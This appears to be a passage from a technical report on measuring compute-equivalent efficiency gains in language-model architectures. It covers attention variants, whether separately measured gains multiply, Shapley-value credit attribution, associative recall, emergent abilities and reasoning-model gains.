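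The perplexity of the CoWindow model matched that of full attention after the first stage and differed by less than 0.01 after the second. For MassAlloc, the difference was below 0.001 in both stages. The smaller savings require this precision because a small rise in loss can cancel them. With the exponent of 0.093 and the irreducible loss of 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues used, a rise of 0.002 nats at a loss of 2.5 would cancel a 3% saving. It would take about 0.02 nats to cancel the gain of 1.40.

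The team also ran MoBA and DSA at the same model size, and both scored lower than full attention. In the CoWindow comparison, MoBA averaged 59.7 on the reasoning tests and DSA averaged 63.3. But the team chose how many tokens MoBA and DSA could read. In the MassAlloc comparison, it allowed DSA only 256 tokens per query, because DSA does about four times as much work on each one, and DSA's average fell to 62.0. These results compare the designs at roughly equal attention work, so they don't show how well DSA would score if it could read more tokens.

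### Attention between layers

Some recent designs change how layers pass information to one another, without changing attention over the text. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual path, and the next layer reads that total. Attention Residuals (Kimi team, 2026) replaces the total with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, so a late layer can use an early layer's output directly. Another design, mHC (manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections), keeps several running totals in parallel.

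Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, extend the Kimi team's idea by taking several weighted averages at once. Each one reads a different version of the earlier outputs, and some versions blend in the outputs for the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. They compared their design with both rivals and with the standard residual path, using mixture-of-experts models with 2.2 to 17.4 billion parameters in total and texts of 8,192 tokens:

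| Design | Gain over the standard residual path at equal loss |
|---|---|
| Multi-Stream Attention Residuals | 1.58 |
| Attention Residuals | 1.35 |
| mHC | 1.30 |

Qin and colleagues calculated a multiplier at each of four model sizes from the standard design's fitted curve, but published only the averages, so readers can't tell whether the multipliers grow or shrink with scale. They also used the same learning rate for all the designs at each size, and part of the gaps between designs could arise because that rate suited some better than others.

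The new design adds about 0.5% to the training FLOP in the larger models, so almost all of the gain comes from better learning. The extra compute grows only in proportion to the text's length, so its share of total compute should not rise with longer contexts. The scaling runs used only one length, so they don't show whether the benefit to learning stays the same on longer texts.

The multiplier for Attention Residuals has better support than the others because two groups that didn't invent the method have measured it. Chu and colleagues use a modified version in NESTOR. When they removed it, the loss rose by 0.073 to 0.086 nats, which they equate to 1.5 to 2 times the compute. Qin and colleagues found a smaller multiplier of 1.35, so the size of the gain seems to depend on the surrounding model, but both groups found a substantial gain. By contrast, the multipliers for NESTOR, CoWindow,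 MassAlloc and Multi-Stream Attention Residuals all come from the people who designed those methods.

### Checking a claimed gain

1. Find the context length for each stage of training. Developers often train mostly on short texts and lengthen them near the end, so a saving measured in the last stage may apply to few of the tokens. Suppose a model like the 14-billion-parameter CoWindow model reads 95% of its tokens at the shorter length and 5% at the longer one. The saving over the whole run is then about 5%, a gain of 1.05 instead of 1.40.

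2. Check what the comparison holds equal and how it counts FLOP. Chu and colleagues matched their models on training tokens and kept NESTOR's FLOP slightly below the baselines'. Under the common shortcut of counting only parameter work, NESTOR would use 4 to 8% more FLOP than the baselines. A comparison at equal parameters can have the opposite fault, because it gives no credit for cheaper attention.

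3. Look for the measured speed of the whole model. On texts of about 128,000 tokens, Shi and colleagues report that CoWindow attention runs 7.4 times as fast as full attention in the forward pass and 8.6 times as fast in the backward pass. These figures cover the attention operation alone. In a model 4,096 numbers wide, if time were proportional to FLOP, the whole training step would be about 2.8 times as fast. The word "speedup" can also be misleading, since the 1.58× that Qin and colleagues call a compute speedup is a ratio of FLOP. By their own estimate, a typical version of their residual path moves about seven times as much data to and from memory as the standard one, so the gain in training time could be smaller.

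4. Check which memory a claimed saving refers to. CoWindow attention needs 7.6 times less working memory than full attention while generating text, but this is the temporary space for the calculation, which comes to only 8.4 MiB on each chip. The model still stores the full KV cache. MassAlloc doesn't shrink the cache either.

5. Ask for results on long inputs that require the model to find specific details, since an average loss can hide failures at this. In one test of CoWindow attention, small models had to recall paired items from texts of about 8,000 tokens. When every group of heads read the same distant stretch of text, the models answered 21% correctly. When each group read a different stretch of the same width, they answered 90% correctly, the same as with full attention.

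## Combining several gains: when factors multiply and when they do not

A current language model differs from a 2017 one in dozens of ways, and researchers often have a separate multiplier for each. Forecasters multiply these to get a total. This is correct if each multiplier measures the gain over the design that the previous change produced. But most multipliers come from separate experiments, and multiplying those assumes that each change gives the same gain regardless of which other changes are present.

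### Successive steps

Suppose a team improves an old design and then adds a mixture of experts. The old design reaches some loss with compute C, and the improved one reaches it with C/f₁(C), where f₁ is the CEG function of the improvement. If f₂ is the CEG function for adding experts to the improved design, the total gain is

f_total(C) = f₁(C) · f₂(C/f₁(C))

This holds however strongly the two changes interact, because f₂ measures the gain from adding experts to the improved design. But the team has to read f₂ at the compute the improved design uses. If the improvement gives a gain of 10 at 10²² FLOP, the improved design needs only 10²¹ FLOP. If experts give a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and 5.5 at 10²¹, the total gain at 10²² FLOP is 10 × 5.5 = 55, not 70.

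Gains that a company measures year by year need the same care. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain is about 3.3. But if the company uses its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, its 2025 methods can match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 2.5.

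Both figures are correct, but multiplying yearly gains gives the true total only if they all refer to the same level of performance. If the company measures each year's gain at that year's larger budget, and gains grow with compute, the product will be lower than the true total, which is how many times as much compute the oldest methods would need to match the newest model.

### Reverting four components at once

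Gundlach and colleagues tested whether separately measured gains multiply. Their 2017-style transformer reverts four parts of the modern one together. They also compared the modern transformer with the LSTM. In both cases the measured gain at a loss of 5.3 was well below the product of the separate gains:

| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| 2017-style to modern transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
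| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 |

The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence, because nearly all of its shortfall comes from the same four components. The predicted gain of 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by about 6.1, the gain from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer. The measured gain of 7.9 is 1.33 multiplied by about 5.9.

The shortfall also depends on how the gain is estimated. The measured values in the table come from fitted scaling laws. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues say that individual training curves would give 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9. For the four components, 2.7 seems fairer, because most of the separate gains also come from individual training runs. The fits are also less reliable at a loss of 5.3, because the rounded fits have the modern transformer reaching it at about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, below the 10¹⁶ FLOP where the fitted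 points start.

If the joint gain is 2.7, the product of the separate gains, 3.55, is too high by a factor of 1.3. A small error in one run could cause this discrepancy. The product combines five ratios, two of them for normalisation, and each ratio compares a variant containing an older part with the same modern model. If that model reached the target with 7% less compute than it typically would, each ratio would be 7% too high and the product 40% too high, but the joint comparison would be only 7% too high. At this loss, a 7% difference in compute changes the loss by about 0.02 nats. The researchers tried only a few learning rates for each variant, so uneven tuning could cause a difference of that size.

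Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine may run far worse than a Model T did, because the rest of the car doesn't suit the engine. Anyone who judged progress by that experiment would overestimate how much engines have improved. Similarly, an old component may hurt performance more in a modern transformer than it did alongside other old components.

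They used the lower figure in their estimate of progress up to 2023. The 2.6× they allow for scale-invariant changes is roughly the measured 1.33 times the 2 they assume for mixture of experts. If they had used the product of 3.55 instead of 1.33, their total would have been about 9,300× rather than 3,360×. In a separate estimate for small models, they multiply the measured 7.9 by published figures of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers to get 75.8×, although they haven't tested those changes together.

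### Adding one change or removing one

The car analogy predicts that the error will go the other way if an experimenter adds new parts to an old design. Suppose that training to a certain loss costs the following amounts, in any unit:

| | Old normalisation | New normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimiser | 100 | 80 |
| New optimiser | 80 | 40 |

Suppose the old design needs 100 units of compute, either of two changes alone reduces this to 80, and both together reduce it to 40. The true gain is 100/40 = 2.5. Removing either change from the modern design doubles the compute from 40 to 80, so multiplying the two effects gives a predicted total gain of 2 × 2 = 4. Adding either change to the old design reduces the compute from 100 to 80, which gives a predicted total gain of 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. The same four measurements therefore make the gains look less than multiplicative when changes are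 removed and more than multiplicative when they are added.

For two changes, the product of the two predictions is always the square of the true gain, so if one prediction is too high by a factor of 1.6, the other is too low by the same factor. That factor is the interaction between the changes. The new optimiser gives a gain of 2x with the new normalisation but only 1.25x with the old, and 2/1.25 = 1.6.

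If the changes overlap, the pattern reverses. Suppose both changes fix the same instability, so either one alone cuts the compute needed from 100 units to 50, and the two together cut it to 40. The actual combined gain is 2.5. Multiplying the gains measured by adding each change alone gives 4, and multiplying those measured by removing each change from the pair gives 1.56.

Gundlach and colleagues removed changes, so their shortfall, if real, suggests that the modern components make one another more effective, not that their gains overlap. A researcher who had added the same components one by one to the 2017-style transformer might have concluded that progress was more than multiplicative. Sanderson and colleagues added changes one by one to a plain GPT-2, but they didn't report the combined gain.

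### Testing combinations

An experimenter can avoid choosing a direction by training many combinations. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a transformer of about 51 million parameters, trained on 300 million tokens. Of the 32 possible combinations, Sengupta trained a balanced set of 16, in which each change appears in eight, with two random seeds for each combination.

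| Change | Average effect on loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | −0.098 |
| Muon optimiser | −0.051 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, in six of the eight layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.019 |
| Gate on the output of attention | +0.002 |

The gate's effect depended on what else was in the model. When added alone to the plain baseline, it lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, about as much as the extra normalisation did on average. Across the 16 combinations, it had almost no effect. Sengupta had narrowed the feed-forward layers to offset the gate's parameters, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from adding a gate without narrowing them.

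Some other pairs of changes overlapped, while others reinforced each other. If effects among three or more changes are negligible, Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 nats in models with full attention but only 0.038 in the hybrids, so the gains from Muon and the hybrid design overlap. Extra normalisation lowered the loss by 0.031 nats in models with experts and 0.008 in models without them, so normalisation and experts reinforce each other.

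Sengupta measured additions to loss, whereas compute multipliers are ratios, but over a range this small, adding the loss changes gives nearly the same result as multiplying the compute gains. With the exponent and irreducible loss from Gundlach and colleagues and a starting loss of 3.9, the four helpful changes correspond to compute multipliers of 1.72, 1.32, 1.22 and 1.11. Their product is 3.1, while a single loss reduction equal to the sum of the four reductions would give a multiplier of 3.2. On the same assumptions, the interaction between Muon and the hybrid is worth about 15% of the compute. A forecaster estimating the total could ignore that interaction, but a developer choosing between two small refinements would need to account for it.

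Running only half of the combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. For example, the measured interaction between Muon and the hybrid may include a joint effect of the gate, normalisation and experts. Running the missing 16 combinations could separate the two, but adding more seeds can't.

The second seed was still valuable. After one seed, Sengupta estimated the run-to-run variation from the spread of the measured effects, a standard shortcut that assumes most effects are zero, and got 0.020 nats. Repeated runs gave 0.0036 nats. With the first estimate, only experts, Muon and the hybrid stood out from the noise, so Sengupta would have missed the benefit of extra normalisation and the interactions.

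Programming errors can also look like interactions, because some appear only in certain configurations. During development, Sengupta found that at one model width, a normalisation routine leaked the next token to the model, which gave an impossibly low loss. The fault had not shown up in tests at smaller widths. The final results exclude the affected runs.

Whether two gains combine well can depend on the architecture. *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimisers, tests two refinements of Muon, one to its learning-rate scaling and one to its use of momentum. In a standard transformer with 1 billion parameters, each refinement alone gave a perplexity of 13.64, and both together gave 13.58. In a Gated DeltaNet model with 340 million parameters, each helped on its own, but their gains were not additive. The improvement from combining them in the transformer is only 0.004 nats, about the size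 of the variation between Sengupta's repeated runs, so confirming the difference between architectures would require repeated runs.

### Dividing the credit

When changes interact, the gain from any one of them has no single value, but people still want to know how much each contributed. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) compares ways of dividing credit among the features of an investment strategy. In one example, either of two features raises performance from 0 to 1, and having both leaves it at 1. Adding each feature alone to the baseline gives each a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Removing each alone from the full strategy gives each a credit of 0. Adding them in sequence gives the correct total of 1, but all the credit goes to whichever was added first.

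Moehle and colleagues recommend the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could have been added. Compute gains multiply along any one order, so the average should use their logarithms. In the earlier example, the optimiser gives a gain of 1.25 if it is added before the normalisation and 2 if it is added after. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives √(1.25 × 2) ≈ 1.58. The normalisation gets the same credit, and the two credits multiply to the true total of 2.5.

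Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, apply the method to ablations in machine learning, with the settings of a training program in place of investment features. They list the four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- The credits add up to the total.
- Changes that contribute equally get equal credit.
- A change that never makes a difference gets none.
- If a performance measure is a weighted sum of others, the credits are the same weighted sum.

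They also measure interactions separately, because the Shapley value averages over them. A credit of 1.58 doesn't show that the optimiser saves only 20% of the cost in the old design but half of it in the improved one, and testing the optimiser on either design alone would not give 1.58. The credit is a fair share of past progress, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict what the optimiser will do for a new model.

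The credits also depend on the reference design, and Wever and colleagues warn that the choice of starting configuration strongly affects the result. Every combination must also be able to reach the target loss with a finite amount of compute. If the old optimiser can't reach it with the new normalisation, the average is undefined, because some orders include that combination.

Calculating exact credits requires testing every combination of changes, which means 16 designs for four changes and 1,024 for ten. Moehle and colleagues point out that random sampling can approximate the average. Testing mainly small groups of changes may also be enough, since Wever and colleagues found that interactions involving only a few settings at a time explained most of the performance improvements in their benchmarks.

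*Who's responsible?* (2019) extends the Shapley value to divide credit between a learning algorithm and its training data. It treats the algorithm as one more contributor alongside the individual training examples and compares it with a reference algorithm.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

Patel and Han also trained many combinations of model recipes and datasets, and found gains of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from models for 2019 to 2025. The model recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, the open counterpart of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection of web pages.

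They describe data as contributing 3.24 times as much as models, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. For gains that multiply, counting doublings is more informative. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and models about 1.9, so data contributed a little under twice as much.

Patel and Han conclude that gains from the model and from the data are mostly independent, because additive effects of the two explain 88% of the variance in scores on OLMES, the set of benchmarks they used. They ran each combination of seven recipes and seven datasets once, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 88% does not describe compute gains. Effects that add in the score will multiply in compute only if every combination gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in compute.

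Even if the grid had measured compute, an additive fit that explained 88% of the variance could leave room for a large interaction. In the made-up example of the optimiser and the normalisation, an additive fit to the logarithms of the four amounts of compute also explains 88% of the variance, yet removing one change at a time overestimates the total gain by 60%. The unexplained 12% in the real grid could be interaction, noise or both, and a single run per combination can't separate them.

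Patel and Han's annual rates suggest that the gains from models and data overlap considerably. In a footnote, they put the gain at 1.24× a year for models, 1.51× for data and 1.57× for both together. Over six years, the joint rate compounds to about 15×. Multiplying the headline gains of 3.7× for models and 12.0× for data gives about 44×, roughly three times the joint gain. Some of the gap may come from converting benchmark scores into compute.

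If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and dataset, the size of each gain depends heavily on which change is made first. The newer model recipe gives a 3.7× gain with the old data but only about 1.25× with the new data, while the newer data gives 12.0× with the old recipe and about 4× with the new one. Averaging the logarithms over the two orders credits data with about 7× and models with about 2.1×. Data contributes more than models in either order.

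Patel and Han acknowledge that scoring models on benchmarks instead of loss made their results noisier. The choice of benchmarks may also affect the size of the data gain. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, an analysis of runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, found that changing the data affected scores much less on a set of tests based on OLMES than on the tests used by DCLM, another data project. A test that is less sensitive to data does not necessarily give a smaller compute gain, because its scores may also rise more slowly with compute.

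Scale is the larger uncertainty, and it could raise or lower the gain from cleaner data. Patel and Han expect clean data to matter less for large models, partly because strict filtering leaves less text. A large model would have to train on that text dozens of times, and they cite evidence that a bigger but lower-quality dataset then works better. Developers also train frontier models on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of data, which makes the shortage worse.

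On the other hand, OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion, so the old dataset is large enough. A run with 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion and would have to go through OpenWebText about 20 times. At that scale, a newer dataset would have an advantage from its size even if its text were no better.

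## Checking whether equal loss means equal ability

Because loss is an average, two designs with the same loss may do well on different tokens. Suppose a new design improves 1% of tokens by a full nat, which means it gives the correct token about 2.7 times as much probability as before, and does exactly as well as the old design on the rest. The average loss falls by 0.01 nats. With a reducible loss of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.093, the compute-equivalent gain is

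(1.00 / 0.99)^(1/0.093) ≈ 1.11

A design that improved every token by 0.01 nats would have the same average gain as one that improved only 1% of tokens, by 1 nat each. If the gain were uniform, 11% more compute would give the old design everything the new one offers. If the gain were concentrated, 11% more compute would bring the old design to the same average through tiny improvements everywhere, but it might still fail on the 1%. Users would notice those failures if, for example, the model had to copy an account number from an earlier page.

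### Recall

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case of this. The researchers trained 17 language models on the same text and compared attention with replacements that need less computation. The replacements did worse mainly at associative recall, which is the ability to use a pairing that appeared earlier in the passage. If an article has mentioned Tim Rice, a model that reads "Tim" again should predict "Rice".

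To find such tokens automatically, they looked for two-token sequences that were repeated within the passage and took the second token of each repeat. They left out sequences that appeared more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model can memorise common ones such as "of the". The remaining recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap in loss.

Three of the models had about 360 million parameters. Hyena mixes earlier tokens using learned filters that don't depend on the text, and RWKV is recurrent.

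| Design | Loss, all tokens | Loss, recall tokens | Loss, other tokens | FLOP relative to attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 | 1 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 | 0.69 |

RWKV is slightly better than attention on ordinary tokens, but on recall tokens it typically assigns the correct answer only about half the probability that attention does. With the exponent and reducible loss from the example above, RWKV would need about 1.5 times its compute to match attention's overall loss. Since it starts with 31% fewer operations, it would then use about as much compute as attention. Attention's gain over RWKV would therefore be about 1.0, and by that measure alone the two designs would be interchangeable. If the reducible loss were 0.5, the gain would be about 1.5.

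Attention's gain over Hyena is far larger on recall tokens. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on these tokens, while a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had 3.43. The Hyena model also trained on five times as many tokens, so it did worse despite using about 100 times the compute. Attention's gain on recall tokens is therefore above 100, compared with about 1.6 when estimated from overall loss at 360 million parameters. Hyena's recall was still improving with size, so these runs don't show whether a much larger Hyena model would catch up.

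Designers had missed the problem because the usual test of recall was too easy. It had one question per text and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, and the attention-free designs could solve it perfectly. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version with several questions at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192. Two-layer attention models solved it with a width of 64 numbers for every text length up to 512 tokens. The attention-free models scored above 90% only when their width was at least equal to the number of tokens in the text.

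Adding a little attention fixed the weakness. The researchers added it to three layers of a simple attention-free model with about 350 million parameters, and perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 1.95, slightly better than the full-attention model's 1.98. Perplexity fell to 2.35 when they applied attention in those layers only to tokens that had appeared before, but stayed at about 6 when they applied it to randomly chosen tokens. This control is good evidence that the model had been missing recall.

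Later recurrent designs changed how they write to their fixed-size state. Plain linear attention only adds to its table, so values stored under similar keys blur together. Gated DeltaNet first erases some of what the table holds under the current key. In the version that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used, the update is

S ← α·S·(I − 2β·k·kᵀ) + v·kᵀ

Here k is a key of length 1, v is the new value, I is the identity matrix, and the model computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. Reading the table with the same key then returns α(1 − 2β) times the old value, plus v. At β = 1/2, only v remains. Merrill and colleagues still kept full attention in a quarter of the layers.

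They compared their 7-billion-parameter hybrid with Olmo 3, a very similar transformer that uses sliding-window attention in the other three quarters of its layers. On RULER, which tests retrieval from long texts, the hybrid scored 92.8 at about 4,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 95.8. At about 64,000 tokens, with the same method for extending the context, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Most of Olmo 3's layers can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so the result at the longer length doesn't show that the hybrid recalls better than a transformer with full attention in every layer.

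### Ranking designs by loss and by task

Researchers call the tasks they use to test a model after pretraining "downstream" tasks. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, pretrained ten designs at several sizes for the same number of steps, fine-tuned them, and compared the pretraining losses with scores on language-understanding tests. Three of their models reached the same loss of 1.61 but scored very differently on SuperGLUE, one of the sets of tests:

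| Design | Parameters | SuperGLUE score | FLOP relative to the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.74 billion | 78.3 | 1 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 68.0 | 1.2 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 58.9 | 1.4 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers that read the input, and MLP-Mixer replaces attention in those layers with a learned mixing of positions. Measured by loss, the transformer's gain is 1.2 over the Funnel Transformer and 1.4 over MLP-Mixer. Measured by SuperGLUE score, the gains are about 8 and 30. These are rough estimates of how many times less compute a transformer would need to match the Funnel Transformer's score of 68.0 and MLP-Mixer's 58.9, interpolated from the scores of smaller transformers in the same study.

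Some of that difference may come from poor fine-tuning. As MLP-Mixer grew, its SuperGLUE score fell from 58.1 to 47.8 and then rose to 58.9, which suggests that at least one run went badly. But MLP-Mixer was far behind the transformer at every size, so fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A larger and newer study found almost the opposite. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected over 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different points in training. They fitted a curve that predicts a model's loss on a test from its loss on general text:

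L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, but replacing a Llama-style transformer with Mamba, a recurrent design, hardly moved it. So if two designs trained on the same data reach the same loss, they should do about equally well on these tests.

The tests were short multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and general knowledge, which don't require a model to find a detail in a long passage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answer, not whether the model chose it. Mamba never scored above chance on one of the science tests, yet its loss there still followed the curve. Their finding is consistent with the recall results, because RWKV also matched attention on the other 93.6% of tokens. It is harder to reconcile with Tay and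 colleagues' results, but those involved fine-tuning and designs that differed more from a standard transformer.

The breadth of the training data may also matter. *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2025) argues that training on every available kind of text makes most tests resemble the training data, which hides differences between designs. On text unlike the training data, designs with the same pretraining loss performed very differently.

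Changes to the training recipe can also separate loss from ability:

- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay. The value that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best downstream scores.
- *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a new design whose scores rose steadily as its loss fell in the first stage of training. In the second stage, lower training loss went with worse scores, probably because the training text had become less like the tests.
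- *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two optimisers on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Their losses differed by 0.017 nats, but average accuracy on seven tasks was almost the same, at 41.7% and 42.0%.

The Mamba result is the weakest of the three. Models of that size score close to chance on several of the tasks, so a difference in ability could easily go undetected.

### Sudden jumps in scores

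Benchmark scores sometimes stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If such jumps are real, a multiplier measured on small models can't predict which abilities a larger model will gain.

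Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring creates most of the jumps. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and the model's loss on each token halves with every tenfold increase in compute. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and errors on different tokens are independent, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power:

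| Relative compute | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Ten-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test with 200 questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero, and the third would get about four right. In a plot of the scores, an ability would seem to appear around the fourth model, although per-token accuracy had been rising all along. Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so actual curves will differ somewhat from this one.

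"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When it counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth rise. When it kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. It also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

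Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat. But they thought strict scoring didn't fully explain the jumps in accuracy, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require getting every part of a long answer right. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it ranks the correct option first.

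Later work has found some jumps that smoother scores don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and C-Eval, performance improved only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This was true whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, or the Brier score, which averages squared errors in the probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together, though only in small models.

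*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on training the same model with different random seeds. On tasks such as addition, the runs split into clusters of success and failure, even when scored on a continuous scale. An average over seeds could then rise smoothly because a growing share of runs succeeds. For such an ability, comparing one run of each design is nearly useless, so experimenters should report how often each design succeeds at each level of compute.

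The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an analysis of more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But a leaderboard mixes many designs and training recipes. If performance jumped at a different model size for each one, the combined curve would still look smooth.

The dispute matters less for a compute-equivalent gain than for a forecast of scores. Suppose a new design is equivalent to exactly ten times the compute at every scale. In the table above, it would raise the old design's score from 0.03% to 1.8% at one level of compute and from 14% to 37% at another. Comparing scores would suggest that the gain had changed, but in both cases the old design needs ten times the compute to match the new one, however the test is scored. The multiplier is therefore reliable as long as the experimenter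 matches scores directly and neither design is stuck at zero or full marks. It becomes unreliable if the experimenter converts points into compute with a straight line, as Davidson and colleagues sometimes had to.

A score near chance is also poor evidence that a design can't do a task. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame, because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction. But PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later beat chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. Only a proof about the design, or a measured curve that has clearly levelled off, could support the claim that a design can't do a task.

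### Reasoning models

The gains from reasoning training, for example, differ from task to task. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach an existing language model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model trained this way.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, August 2025) expresses this improvement as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against training compute for a family of ordinary models, then used it to estimate each reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain over the ordinary model it was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9x. Across three science and maths benchmarks and several pairs of models, the gains ranged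 from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

The gain varied even between these similar tests. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on a mock version of the AIME maths competition as on GPQA Diamond. On about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, so their gain there was about 1. They showed little or no advantage at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. Ho and Berg suspect that tasks with checkable answers benefit most because they give a clear training signal. Benchmarks tend to have checkable answers, so benchmark results probably make the gain look more general than it is.

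The extra training probably used less than 20% of the base model's compute. Most of the extra compute is used when people run the model. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. Ho and Berg estimate that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain were 10, each would have contributed a factor of about 3.

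These estimates are rough, as Ho and Berg acknowledge. They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on, and they ignored other improvements between models. The S-shaped curve also magnifies errors at high scores. An error of two points near 95% shifts the logarithm of the estimated compute about five times as much as one near 50%. For the largest gains, the "equivalent" ordinary model may also be impossible to build, because there isn't enough text to train it. But only very large errors could explain the difference between the gain on competition maths and the gain on fiction.

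### Reporting one gain per ability

Since the gain can be 1 on some tasks and 100 on others, a claim about a new design needs a separate number for each ability. Merrill and colleagues' results for their hybrid can serve as an example. The comparison with Olmo 3 is at the end of pretraining, except for the retrieval test, which came after both models had trained on longer texts:

| Ability | Result | Hybrid's gain |
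|---|---|---|
| Predicting web text | same loss with 35% fewer tokens | 1.5 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | same accuracy with 49% fewer tokens | 2.0 |
| Writing code | 17.1 against 19.6 for Olmo 3 | below 1 |
| General question answering | 66.8 against 68.5 for Olmo 3 | below 1 |
| Retrieval at about 64,000 tokens | 76.9 against 70.9 for Olmo 3 | above 1 |

The last three rows show only which design did better, because converting those scores into compute would require a curve of score against compute for each test. The two results below 1 come from a single run of each design. The hybrid was ahead on both after a second stage of training, but that stage used different batch sizes and data for the two models, so the comparison at the end of pretraining is cleaner.

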